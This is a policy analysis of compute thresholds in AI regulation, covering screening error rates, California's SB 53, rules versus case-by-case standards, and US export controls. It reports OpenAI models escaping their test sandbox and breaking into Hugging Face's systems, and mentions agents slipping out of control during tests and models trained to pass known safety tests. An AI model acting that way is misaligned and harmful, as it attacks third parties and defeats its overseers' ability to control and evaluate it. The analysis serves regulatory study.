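With a loss of $90 million, this holds up to a 44% probability of danger, so the regulator should evaluate the flagged models. With a loss of $990 million, the limit falls to about 7%. The regulator should then impose the duties on all 40 flagged models immediately and evaluate the 160 unflagged ones, which each have a 1.25% chance of being dangerous. It would catch 9.8 of the 10 dangerous models but also regulate about 48 harmless ones. Pokharel and colleagues also simulated this reverse arrangement, giving the second test to people whose first result was negative. Joint sensitivity rose to 97%, compared with 63% when the second test went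 to people whose first result was positive.

The case for using compute only as a filter therefore depends on how much harm a missed model would cause and how well each test works. The calculation assumes that a model is either fully regulated or not regulated at all, so it leaves out the value of learning which safeguards a model needs.

### What breaks the simple model

The product rule assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes. When their errors are related, the formula needs a correction, which *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for an infectious disease in sheep, gives as a covariance:

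joint sensitivity = sensitivity of test 1 × sensitivity of test 2 + covariance

The covariance is positive if the dangerous models that compute flags are also the ones that evaluations catch most easily. In the invented group, this correction can barely change the number of dangerous models caught. If the evaluation would still catch 9 of the 10 overall, the two-stage scheme catches between 7 and 8. The number of false alarms can change far more, because the evaluation would raise 19 across all the harmless models, and anywhere from none to all of those could fall among the 32 that compute flags.

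There is some reason to expect both tests to wrongly flag the same models. A model large enough to exceed the compute threshold may also have enough broad scientific knowledge to do well on a biology quiz, without being able to guide anyone through an attack. The quiz then removes fewer false positives than the product rule predicts, since that rule treats the two tests' errors as independent. A practical exercise, in which amateurs try to complete a task with the model's help, would probably share fewer errors with the compute threshold than a quiz does.

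Repeating an evaluation has a similar limitation. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) looks at patients who took the same bowel cancer test twice. The first test caught 9 of 10 cancers. If the errors had been independent, counting a positive result on either test should have raised sensitivity to 99%. It stayed at 90% because the second test missed the same cancer as the first. Ten cases are too few for a precise estimate, but whatever made the first test miss a cancer could also make the second test miss it.

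Monaghan and colleagues treat sensitivity and specificity as stable properties of a test, which is reasonable in medical screening, where patients mostly can't adjust their results. An AI developer, however, knows the compute threshold and can plan a training run that stops just below it. If the developers of 3 of the 8 flagged dangerous models did this, the first stage would catch 5 of the 10 dangerous models, and the two-stage scheme would catch 4.5 instead of 7.2. *Beyond Training* lists several ways to stay below a threshold with little loss of ability, such as reusing parts of existing models or expanding a smaller one. A developer has more reason to do so when crossing the threshold brings the full duties than when it brings only an evaluation, so the same threshold's sensitivity and specificity could differ between the two uses.

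The second stage is less effective when evaluations miss hidden abilities. If the evaluation caught 60% of the dangerous models it examined, the two-stage scheme would catch 4.8 of the 10, compared with 8 for compute alone. With the original invented costs, the second stage is worth having only if the evaluation catches at least about 66% of the dangerous models it examines. Below that, the extra misses cost more than the regulator saves by clearing harmless models.

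A regulator may not know which side of that figure it is on. Doctors could compare PSA density with a biopsy, but no comparable reference test exists for dangerous abilities in AI models. Two-stage screening also leaves the filter's misses undetected, because nobody examines the models that the filter doesn't flag. Fanshawe and colleagues call this problem partial verification, and warn that accuracy estimates are biased unless analysts correct for it. Evaluating a random sample of unflagged models would help, but slowly, since a sample of 20 from the 160 unflagged models would have less than a one-in-four chance of including either of the 2 dangerous ones.

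Finally, the example assumes that a model stays the same after screening. The Minnesota programme had trouble with babies whose hormone levels rose only after the sample was taken, and some other programmes collect a second sample later for this reason. AI models can also gain abilities after evaluation, for instance when a developer gives them more time to reason. Heim and Koessler want evaluators to apply such improvements during testing, so that the results cover what the model could soon do. They also want the evaluation repeated periodically and whenever changes amount to a new family of models, but not after every minor update.

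### What a regulator can know before training

In the Covid-19 simulation, the rapid test took half an hour and the laboratory test a day. The wait for the second stage can be much longer with AI models, because a developer knows how much compute a training run will use before it starts, but most evaluations need a trained model. According to Heim and Koessler, researchers have tried to forecast models' abilities before training, but the forecasters disagree so much that the results are probably still unreliable.

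Developers can evaluate unfinished versions of a model during the training run, which gives earlier warning if an ability appears. A reassuring result at that stage is weaker evidence about the finished model, since the model is still learning and the developer has not yet added the later improvements.

Until the evaluation is complete, a two-stage scheme therefore works like a one-stage scheme, and the regulator has to treat all 40 flagged models alike, although 32 are harmless. A perfect, free evaluation would make the compute filter unnecessary for judging finished models, but it would still come too late to decide which training runs to protect from theft.

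## Do dangerous models fall below the line?

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, said that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10^26 operations, the figure in California's law. Some of these models advanced the frontier of AI capability, and some needed much less than 10^26 operations, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). In the invented group of 200 models, a compute threshold missed two dangerous models out of ten. Nobody has measured the real share, but it could be much higher if companies can build frontier models without reaching the threshold.

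### What Anthropic disclosed

McCandlish did not give totals for individual models or say which ones were below 10^26. A company that sells models in several sizes could truthfully say "most" because of its small ones, so the claim about frontier models matters more. Even if that claim is true, Anthropic's strongest models could be above the line. Vladimir Nesov makes this point about the Mythos and Fable models in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. If even one model is above the line, Anthropic is a frontier developer under California's law. Any duty that the law ties to a particular frontier model would still not apply to models below the line.

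The method of counting is also unclear. According to backslashN, who started the discussion, McCandlish later clarified that the figures include the training stages after pre-training. They may or may not include the generation of synthetic training data, which the European Commission counts if the data are not public. A model that used 8 × 10^25 operations for training and another 3 × 10^25 for synthetic data would exceed 10^26 only if both were counted.

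Anthropic has an interest in this debate. It supported California's law, SB 53, and called 10^26 a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended lowering the figure for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish says the change might affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently, and that revealing this hurts it competitively. A company that asks for more regulation of its own models is somewhat more believable than one that asks for less. But the disclosure also advertises Anthropic's efficiency and supports its wider argument that AI could soon improve much faster without much larger training runs, as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms. McCandlish also admits that the company can't see other developers' training figures.

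McCandlish co-wrote the 2020 scaling-laws paper behind the usual formula for estimating training compute. He now thinks that compute tracks frontier progress less accurately than outsiders expect, and that much of the recent improvement came from better algorithms. This weakens Transformer's defence of the compute filter, which relied on new dangers appearing first in the models trained with the most compute.

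How much it weakens that defence depends on whether the most capable models are still the ones trained with the most compute, which Anthropic did not disclose. If they are, the problem is only that 10^26 is too high, and a lower threshold would catch them. But if models with less compute now regularly outperform models with more, the problem is using compute at all, because any threshold low enough to catch the dangerous models would also catch a great many harmless ones. McCandlish's proposals cover both cases, since he wants a lower threshold and also wants regulators to consider what models can do and how fast AI is accelerating research.

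The disclosure is about capable models, which are not necessarily dangerous. A model can be among the best at mathematics or programming and still be of little use to an attacker. McCandlish did not say that any model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations had failed a safety evaluation.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their test environment during internal testing and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools. The models were clearly dangerous, but it is unclear whether they fell below the 10^26 threshold. OpenAI named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, but its account did not establish whether either was above or below the threshold. Ifeng notes that large AI companies usually keep their training totals secret for competitive reasons.

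SB 53 had been in force since 1 January. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. OpenAI did not have to report the hack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at that office, said at a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

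At the hearing, that threshold concerned harm, not compute. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that an incident counts only if it kills or injures someone or causes catastrophic harm, and that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local reports that dangerously deceptive behaviour also counts, but only outside an evaluation. The break-in fell outside the definition both because it physically hurt nobody and because it began in a test.

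McCandlish instead says that relying on the 10^26 threshold alone left the incident outside regulation. Both explanations can be true, because a developer has to report an incident only if the compute test covers the model and the incident meets the definition. The table shows what each change to the law would have done. The "wider definition" includes serious security breaches during tests.

| Change to SB 53 | Duty to report if the 10^26 test covered the models | Duty to report if it did not |
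|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Lower compute threshold only | No | No |
| Wider definition of an incident only | Yes | No |
| Both | Yes | Yes, if the models exceed the new threshold |

The narrow definition is the better-supported explanation for why the law did not cover these models. Widening it would have been enough to cover them if their training compute was above 10^26 operations, but lowering the compute threshold alone would not have covered them, however much compute they used. The threshold is therefore at most a second reason they were excluded.

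One remark at the August hearing fits McCandlish's version better. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's "thresholds" when it passed. She also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law. Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for reporting incidents. But those thresholds concern the harm an incident causes, and she was talking about which companies met the thresholds, which depends on compute. She may have meant that no company had yet trained a large enough model. If so, the law may have had no frontier developers to regulate when it passed.

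Lawmakers had narrowed both parts of the bill before passing it. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments made to meet opponents' concerns. One excluded models below the compute threshold, which an earlier version had covered, and others limited some kinds of incident to cases of actual harm. In September 2025, as the bill was becoming law, Winshell (2025) warned in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that developers would have to report hacking incidents only if they caused physical harm. Lawmakers thus chose to exclude smaller models, even though the state's governor had vetoed an earlier bill, SB 1047, partly because a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models might give the public a false sense of security.

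Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident because its duties could be triggered in several ways. That is plausible for the bill's audit and shutdown provisions, which did not depend on anyone getting hurt. But SB 1047 also used the 10^26 threshold to define a covered model, so if OpenAI's models were below it, Wiener's claim would hold only if the bill covered them in some other way.

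### Two proposed repairs

OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August 2026 to strengthen it. The company wants the law to cover frontier models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. OpenAI defines such an incident as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

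This would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, provided that the models counted as frontier models, but it is otherwise quite narrow. A model that took over a stranger's website without touching confidential information might fall outside it, as would one that deceived its own developer without affecting anyone else. The request, as Constantin describes it, would not change the compute threshold. But a model still in training has used only part of its final compute, so a run that will end at 1.2 × 10^26 operations is below California's threshold for most of its length. A law that covers such models has to use the planned total, as Executive Order 14110 did.

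In November California published its own recommendations, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the governor had ordered in September. The press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), lists three main proposals. The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. It would expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

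The first proposal addresses the law's limited scope, because standards for all AI companies would reach developers below 10^26. The second addresses the narrow definition of an incident. Since the state proposes to fix both, its recommendations are not evidence that it blames the compute threshold for the unreported hack, and they do not include a lower threshold. Taken literally, the proposal for independent testing at every AI company would remove the filter and bring back the burden that compute thresholds exist to avoid, so a bill would probably need to exempt small or harmless projects. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

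More broadly, the state depends on developers for its information. LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its 'rogue' AI agent hack* (2026) reports that California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, blaming the hack on a lack of safeguards. According to Radar Digital's *California sues OpenAI over safety failures in AI agent tests* (2026), the attorney general's office says OpenAI lost control of its agents on more than 80 occasions during tests and publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. If these allegations are right, the public learned of about a third of the incidents through voluntary disclosure, even at a company large enough to attract a lot of attention. Nobody has comparable figures for small developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, lists better reporting of serious incidents to the government among the improvements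 California still has to make.

### Why the count can miss an increase in ability

A model can become more capable without a larger training total in several ways, and each affects the count differently.

Better algorithms let models reach the same abilities with less compute. Nesov's rough guess is that the methods that arrived in 2026 make training three times as efficient. If so, the invented model, with 4.8 × 10^25 operations, would perform about as well as an older model trained with 1.4 × 10^26. It would have the abilities that California's threshold of 10^26 was meant to catch, with less than half that compute. Nesov applies the same factor to Fable 5.0, which he supposes took 3 × 10^26 operations. A developer with the new methods could match it with 10^26, exactly at the threshold. The guess could easily be wrong, but even with a twofold gain, the invented model would perform about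 as well as an older model trained with 9.6 × 10^25 operations, within 4% of the threshold.

Another measure, pretraining loss, could detect this kind of progress. It measures how badly a model predicts text after its first long training stage. If better algorithms make a model predict text more accurately, its loss falls even though its compute stays the same. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on loss. Jared Kaplan, who co-wrote the scaling-laws paper with McCandlish, responded for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which published the company's own loss figures. He considers loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches a model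 to write code or solve scientific problems, so a limit on loss would account for better pretraining but not better reinforcement learning. A compute count that includes the later stages rises when a developer uses more compute on them, but does not change when the developer uses the same amount more effectively.

Distillation may be another loophole. A company could train a large "teacher" model above 10^25 operations, keep it off the European market, and use it to train a "student" that needs less compute and is nearly as capable. The company would then sell only the student there. Zach Harned of the law firm Fenwick described this in 2024 in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, but added that it might fail because the AI Act lets the Commission classify models on other grounds. The compute threshold alone would not stop it, since the Commission's guidelines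 don't count the teacher's training toward the student's total. Nesov speculates that Anthropic did something similar for ordinary commercial reasons, and that its model Opus 4.8 learned partly from the larger Mythos. If he is right, some of the models McCandlish counts as below 10^26 may owe part of their ability to a training run above it.

The third way is to use more computation after training. At about two operations per parameter, the invented model needs about 8 × 10^11 operations to produce one token. Suppose its developer lets it attempt a hard task 1,000 times, writing 100,000 tokens of reasoning each time, and keeps the best result:

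1,000 × 100,000 × (8 × 10^11) = 8 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about 1/600,000 of the compute used to train the model. It could let the model complete a task it would otherwise fail, but it adds nothing to the training total. Even if a law did count it, it would be far too small to move the model across a threshold.

Developers can also combine several models. Harned describes an experiment that linked six openly available models so that each could see the others' answers. Together they beat GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, on an automated test of chat quality, although each had been trained with less than 10^26 operations. A good chat score is weak evidence of danger, but lawmakers still have to decide whether to count such models separately or together. Six models trained with 2 × 10^25 operations each are all below California's threshold, but their total, 1.2 × 10^26, is above it. OpenAI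 attributed the Hugging Face attack to a combination of models too. A regulator who evaluated each of them alone might have underestimated what they could do together.

### A miss affects both uses

In the invented group of 200 models, suppose that better algorithms and distillation reduce the number of dangerous models above the threshold from 8 to 4. A law that uses compute alone catches 4 of the 10 dangerous models. A law that also evaluates the flagged models catches 3.6 on average, because the evaluation misses a tenth of the dangerous ones. Using the threshold as a first filter still spares most of the harmless models above it, but neither law catches the six dangerous models below it.

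The result changes if a regulator can also designate models below the threshold. Suppose it finds 3 of the 6 dangerous models that the threshold missed. The total rises to 7 under the compute-alone law and to 6.6 under the filter. Strictly speaking, compute is then no longer the sole condition in the first law, since designation leads to the same duties. Designation is also easier to build into a law that uses compute as a filter. That law already needs testers and a definition of dangerous ability, and the regulator can use both to assess a smaller model when there is a reason to. Lawmakers would have to add a test of danger to a law that relies on compute alone.

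The regulator also needs a way to learn which small models to examine. If only developers above the compute threshold must report incidents, the regulator may never hear about a serious incident at a smaller company. Requiring every developer to report incidents would be much cheaper than evaluating every model, and it would give the regulator evidence about models below the threshold, though only after something had gone wrong.

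Missing a dangerous model can be worse under proposals that use compute to ban or license training, because somebody may be deliberately hiding the project. backslashN calls Anthropic's disclosure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, since a secret project might need less equipment than the agreements' designers assumed. Nesov replies that this depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require, which may still be more than 10^26.

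Designation can also come too late. Once training is over, a regulator can no longer require security during the run. And if the developer has already published the parameters, as the makers of many open models do, people will have copies that no regulator can recall.

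## When is a fixed number better law than a judgement made case by case?

Under a compute threshold, an official only has to check whether a developer counted its training operations correctly. To designate a model below the threshold, the official has to judge how dangerous it is. Legal scholars have long distinguished the first kind of law, called a rule, from the second, called a standard. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard, because a court decides what was reasonable only after the drive.

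The choice between fixed rules and standards applied case by case comes up throughout the law. *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (Ehrlich and Posner, 1974) applied economics to it, and *The Justices of Rules and Standards* (Sullivan, 1992) used the distinction to discuss the US Supreme Court. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) helps most with compute thresholds. It distinguishes the two by timing, because lawmakers settle the content of a rule before people act, while a court or regulator settles the content of a standard afterwards.

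### Covering too much and too little

A law is over-inclusive if it covers cases that its purpose gives no reason to cover, and under-inclusive if it leaves out cases it ought to cover. A compute threshold can be both, because it can cover a large harmless model and leave out a small dangerous one.

A rule rests on a generalisation and still applies where the generalisation is false. A compute threshold assumes that very large training runs tend to produce dangerous abilities, so it can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. Lawmakers have to accept some of these errors if they want developers to be able to plan around the number. If officials ignored it whenever it didn't fit, developers could no longer rely on it, and the law would have become a standard applied case by case.

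*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar comparison for advanced AI, using "principles" for what Kaplow calls standards. It describes rules as often over- or under-inclusive, and principles as usually neither. This is true of the wording of a principle such as "AI systems should be safe and secure", which allows for every circumstance, but the official who applies it also makes mistakes. In the invented group of 200 models, the evaluation wrongly flagged a tenth of the harmless ones. A compute threshold's mistakes therefore have to be compared with those of the people and tests that would otherwise decide.

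A crude rule also makes some mistakes because it is crude, not because lawmakers fixed it in advance. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, separates how detailed a law is from when that detail is supplied. Lawmakers could publish a long formula that weighs compute, the type of training data and test scores, and it would still be a rule. A regulator who asked only whether a training run was unusually large for its time would be applying a very simple standard. It is therefore unfair to conclude that rules fit badly by comparing a one-line rule with a thorough judgement.

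This defence of rules is limited for AI because lawmakers can only write down details they already know. If nobody can yet tell which mix of data, compute and training methods makes a model dangerous, a longer formula may identify dangerous models no better than a short one. Waiting has some value in a new field because people learn more in the meantime, and a standard lets the regulator use that knowledge.

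### Three costs and a break-even point

Kaplow's comparison counts the cost of writing a law, the cost to people of learning what it requires, and the cost to officials of applying it. A rule usually costs more to write, because lawmakers have to work out the answers in advance. A standard usually costs more to learn and to apply, because each company has to predict what an official will decide and the official then has to decide it. Lawmakers pay the first cost once, but the other two come up in every case. If a rule costs R more to write than a standard, it pays off when:

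R < number of cases × saving per case

Suppose R is $2 million for both a law on training advanced AI models and a law on storing a common industrial solvent. Five companies develop such models, and 5,000 use the solvent. These figures are invented.

| | Five AI developers | 5,000 solvent users |
|---|---|---|
| Extra cost of writing a rule | $2 million | $2 million |
| Saving per company on legal advice | $60,000 | $700 |
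| Saving per company on enforcement | $40,000 | $300 |
| Total saving | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Cheaper form | Standard | Rule |

The rule saves a hundred times more per AI developer than per solvent user because developers' cases are more complicated, but there are only a thousandth as many developers. It would be worth having if it applied to more than 20 developers, or to more than 2,000 solvent users.

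If each of the five developers trains four models a year and needs a new answer for each, there are 20 cases a year. The rule then recovers its cost in one year and is worth writing if it lasts longer than that. If lawmakers have to replace it every six months at the same cost, it never recovers that cost. The number of cases may also grow. If the forecast of 81 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028 is right, the rule would save $8.1 million at $100,000 a model.

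A standard can get cheaper with use. Once a regulator has published ten decisions, the eleventh developer may be able to predict the outcome almost as easily as under a rule. The extra cost of the standard would then stop growing at about $1 million, half the cost of writing the rule. But earlier decisions are a useful guide only if the cases are similar, and a model with a new kind of ability may be unlike any earlier one.

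### When mistakes cost more than lawyers

Kaplow's other main argument is that when people can find out what a rule requires more easily than they can predict what a standard will require, they are more likely to act as the law intends under the rule. Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, also looks at incentives, but does not assume that people always respond to law as rational-choice theory predicts. Even a company with good lawyers may misread a standard, for instance by sincerely believing that its existing precautions are the reasonable ones.

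The simple condition leaves out two things that can matter more than legal fees: how much better people comply with a rule, and how much worse the rule fits. A fuller version is:

R < number of cases × (saving per case + value of better compliance − cost of poorer fit)

The example of two-stage screening assumed that regulating a harmless model wastes $10 million. Suppose a compute threshold wrongly covers one more model in every ten than a regulator's judgement would. The extra errors then cost an average of $1 million per model, ten times what the rule saves on lawyers and officials. If compliance is no better under the rule, applying it to more models only increases the loss.

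Suppose there is also a 2% chance per model that a developer facing a vague standard wrongly believes itself exempt and leaves a dangerous model unprotected. Avoiding that mistake is worth $1.8 million per model. The rule is then better than the standard by $900,000 per model, which justifies its $2 million cost even if only five developers train one model each.

With stakes this high, the cost of writing the law hardly matters. Whether a fixed number is better depends on two error rates that nobody has measured, and a small change in either can reverse the answer. Using compute only as a first filter makes the answer less sensitive to the rate of wrongly flagged models. Each such model would cost $1 million for the evaluation plus a one-in-ten chance of $10 million in needless duties, for an expected total of $2 million instead of $10 million. The average cost of this error per model therefore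 falls from $1 million to $200,000.

### Which form suits compute?

The small number of developers and the speed of change both favour a standard judged case by case. Anthropic's disclosure suggests that better training methods can make a figure like 10^26 outdated within a few years. A standard that covered "models able to cause a catastrophe" would not have needed updating when training became more efficient.

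Schuett and colleagues add that the leading developers can live with legal uncertainty, since they have millions of customers and are worth billions. This is convincing for a company that knows it will be covered. But a start-up that cannot tell whether it is covered may have to pay for legal advice or give up a project before it has any revenue.

For duties that start before training, such as security, timing is a much stronger argument for a fixed number than savings on legal fees. Under a standard based on what the finished model can do, the developer has to commit the money before it can know whether the duties apply. Schuett and colleagues likewise see little sense in tying such duties to abilities that may appear unpredictably during training. A law could refer to abilities the developer should have expected, but it would then depend on unreliable forecasts.

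A regulator's lack of expertise can be an argument for rules or for principles. An office with few specialists can check a count of operations more easily than it can judge a model's danger, which favours a rule. But Schuett and colleagues use the same weakness to argue for principles. They reason that most of the expertise is inside the companies, so regulators are badly placed to write detailed safety rules and can more easily assess whether a company's precautions are adequate than specify them from scratch. The two arguments concern different tasks, since applying a compute threshold takes little expertise while writing a good list of safety measures takes a lot.

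Distrust of officials is another reason to prefer a fixed number. A standard gives officials discretion, which they can use to favour a national champion or punish a company that criticised the government. Schuett and colleagues list bias and arbitrariness among the risks of principles, although they note that discretion also lets a regulator treat companies with a good record differently. Developers can exploit discretion too. Kaplow's comparison assumes that compliance costs are public knowledge. If only the developer knows them, it can exaggerate them to get a lenient judgement, whereas with a number fixed in advance it has nothing to bargain over in its own case. Companies can still lobby over the number, but they have to do so before lawmakers set it, and the result applies to every company.

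### Who falls under the law, and what must they do?

Lawmakers face the choice between rules and standards twice. They have to define who falls under the law, which is its scope, and what those people must do, which is the required conduct. Either part can be a rule or a standard, so there are four combinations:

| | Conduct set by a rule | Conduct set by a standard |
|---|---|---|
| Scope set by a rule | Developers above 10^26 operations must run a fixed list of tests | Developers above 10^26 operations must keep the risk of catastrophe acceptably low |
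| Scope set by a standard | Developers of dangerous models must run a fixed list of tests | Every developer whose model could foreseeably hurt someone must take reasonable care |

The bottom-right combination resembles ordinary negligence law, under which people owe reasonable care to those they might foreseeably harm. Much of the case for compute thresholds supports the top-right combination, in which a precise number sets the law's scope and an open-ended duty governs conduct.

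Kaplow's condition helps to explain why, because questions about whom the law covers arise in more cases than questions about what it requires. Suppose 5,000 companies train or adapt AI models and only five do advanced work. All 5,000 need to know whether the law covers them, but only the five need to know exactly what it requires. The question of scope is therefore like the solvent example, where a rule was cheaper, and the question of conduct is like the example of the five developers, where a standard was cheaper.

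Schuett and colleagues reach much the same combination. They want most duties to be principles at first and to apply only to companies that develop the most advanced models, and they describe compute thresholds as the most popular way to identify those models. They too treat the threshold as an initial filter, but Schuett, Anderljung and Koessler also wrote the earlier paper on risk thresholds, so this is not independent support for the filter view.

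Their chapter is more original on conduct. They base how specific a duty should be on how well people understand the risk, whether anyone knows which behaviour would reduce it, how important legal certainty is, and how far the companies' interests match the public's. They then consider whether the legislature, a regulator, or a body that writes voluntary technical standards should fill in the details. (Technical standards contain detailed specifications, so they are usually closer to rules than to standards in Kaplow's sense.) The choice depends partly on who can update the details fastest, and legislatures are usually the slowest.

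Schuett and colleagues apply these questions to nine safety practices that the British government listed before its AI summit in 2023. They conclude that the law should state most of these duties in abstract terms for now. For example, a law could require adequate testing without naming the tests, because methods for drawing out a model's hidden abilities are still changing quickly. Reporting is an exception, since lawmakers can already specify what kinds of information developers should provide.

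Open duties are useful only if somebody checks how companies interpret them. Schuett and colleagues therefore combine principles with close oversight, including powers to obtain information and perhaps officials who work permanently in the developers' offices. They also want governments to build expertise urgently. As good practice emerges, the duties should become more specific.

Schuett and colleagues state the assumptions behind this advice. One of them, that developers' interests differ from the public's, can support either rules or principles. It is a reason not to let companies decide for themselves what a principle means, but a company with the wrong incentives can also follow a detailed rule to the letter and defeat its purpose. If safety measures were better understood, or if legal certainty were a central aim, Schuett and colleagues might prefer more rules, and they mention a legal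 limit on training compute as one possibility.

Law can move from rules to principles, as it did for nuclear power in the United States. Regulators began with specific requirements for power plants. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 showed that these could not prevent serious failures, and companies found them too burdensome, so from the 1990s the regulator moved towards principles. Schuett and colleagues note that the first nuclear regulators knew more than the industry because the technology came out of the military, whereas AI regulators know less than the AI industry.

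California's law on frontier models contains a more recent example of a conduct rule that was too narrow. Its fairly precise definition of a critical safety incident excluded the break-in at Hugging Face. A duty to report "any serious loss of control over a model" would probably have covered the break-in, if the law covered the models at all. Developers would have had to guess which smaller mishaps counted as serious, but they could have reported the doubtful ones with little effort. An open-ended duty is therefore easier to accept for reporting than for security, which is expensive.

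### A presumption is partly a rule and partly a standard

A rebuttable presumption works like a rule until a developer challenges it. An official then has to judge that particular model, as they would under a standard.

Under this arrangement, officials judge only the contested cases. In the invented group, a threshold flagged 40 models. If ten developers challenge the presumption and each case costs $100,000 to decide, the total is $1 million, compared with $4 million for judging all 40. The other 30 developers get a quick answer, although some may accept duties that shouldn't apply to them because a challenge is too much trouble.

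If the regulator accepts any plausible challenge, the threshold does little more than determine who must argue first. Even with a strict regulator, a rebuttable presumption corrects only over-inclusion, because a developer below the threshold has no presumption to rebut.

European law also uses presumptions about conduct, which help the company rather than burden it. Schuett and colleagues explain that if a company follows a technical standard written by an officially appointed body, the authorities presume that it complies with the law behind the standard. A cautious developer can follow the standard and be fairly sure that it complies. Another developer can try a better method, but must then show that the method satisfies the law.

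### Staying just under the line

Developers can see exactly how to avoid a fixed threshold. Suppose a company plans a training run of 1.05 × 10^25 operations and expects the duties that apply above 10^25 to cost it $10 million. It could save that amount by cutting the run by about 6%, to 9.9 × 10^24 operations. The model would be slightly worse, but if errors shrink smoothly with compute, few users would notice.

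The same cut saves the company much less under a standard. If a regulator judges the finished model by its danger, the smaller run might lower the chance of coming under the law from 50% to 49%. The expected saving is then $100,000, compared with $10 million under a fixed number. With a first filter, the saving falls between the two. If crossing the line leads only to a $1 million evaluation with a one-in-ten chance of a false alarm, a developer with a harmless model saves about $2 million by staying below it.

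Rules of conduct also encourage gaming. Schuett and colleagues give the example of Volkswagen, which fitted diesel cars with software that reduced emissions during official tests and let them rise on the road. An AI developer that knows the exact questions in a required safety test could similarly train its model to answer them reassuringly without removing the dangerous ability.

Case-by-case standards also have weaknesses. Nobody knows exactly where the line is, so a standard's effect depends on each company's attitude to risk. A cautious developer may abandon a harmless project, while a reckless one may take the chance that no official will investigate. A badly worded standard can also discourage testing. If the law applies only to models that the developer knows to be dangerous, a developer can avoid it by never testing. To prevent this, the law would have to cover what a careful developer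 should have known, and a court would have to work that out after the harm had occurred.

Lawmakers can combine a fixed threshold with a standard that officials apply case by case to make avoidance harder, as some countries do in tax law. The law could treat a training run as above the threshold if the developer split it up or stopped it early mainly to escape the duties. Officials would have to work out the developer's motive, which is difficult because a developer might also stop early to save money on chips. But this uncertainty would mainly affect developers close to the threshold. A company that trains one small model with 10^23 operations could still be confident that the duties did not apply.

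## When has compute alone decided what a developer must or may do?

The United States came closest to regulating by compute alone in January 2025, with an export rule that required a licence to send certain AI models abroad if their training had used at least 10^26 operations. Officials never enforced it. A Senate bill and a draft treaty from later that year would make more depend on training compute, but neither has become law.

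### A licence to export model weights

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) controls exports for the US Commerce Department. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) covered model weights, or parameters. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. BIS argued that even one leak could permanently give a terrorist group the model's full abilities, and that copies would then be hard to stop. It therefore adopted a presumption of denial, which means officials start from refusal when they review an application.

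BIS called training compute a "reasonable proxy" for performance and promised to consider better measures as they appeared. It cited a consensus that more compute improves performance when the model's design stays the same. But the rule applied its threshold of 10^26 operations to AI models of every design, so a weather model and a chatbot trained above it would have needed the same licence.

BIS chose 10^26 partly by estimating where export controls could still make a difference. It wrote that smaller models had already "shown concerning capabilities", but controls on them would not work because their weights were stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar models.

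The rule also had large exceptions. It did not cover models whose weights the developer had published. BIS knew of no published model above 10^26 operations, and judged that the benefits to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the time being. A company could also train a published model further and keep the result private without needing a licence, as long as the extra training stayed within 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of a benchmark figure, whichever was higher. (BIS's explanation of the rule gives 2 × 10^25, but the legal text has the higher number.)

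The benchmark figure came from another exception. BIS saw no point in restricting a private model if anyone could download a better one. The legal text therefore exempted any model trained with fewer operations than it would take, using the most efficient published methods, to match the best published model. Suppose that figure was 3 × 10^26. For a recipient with no other exception, the rule would have worked like this:

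| Model | Training compute | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The invented model from earlier sections | 4.8 × 10^25 | No, it is below 10^26 |
| A private model, better than the best published one | 2 × 10^26 | No, it is below 3 × 10^26 |
| A private model, worse than the best published one | 4 × 10^26 | Yes |
| The best published model | 5 × 10^26 | No, anyone can download it |
| A private model trained mostly on text from a private 3.5 × 10^26 model | 6 × 10^25 | Yes, the larger model's training counts too |

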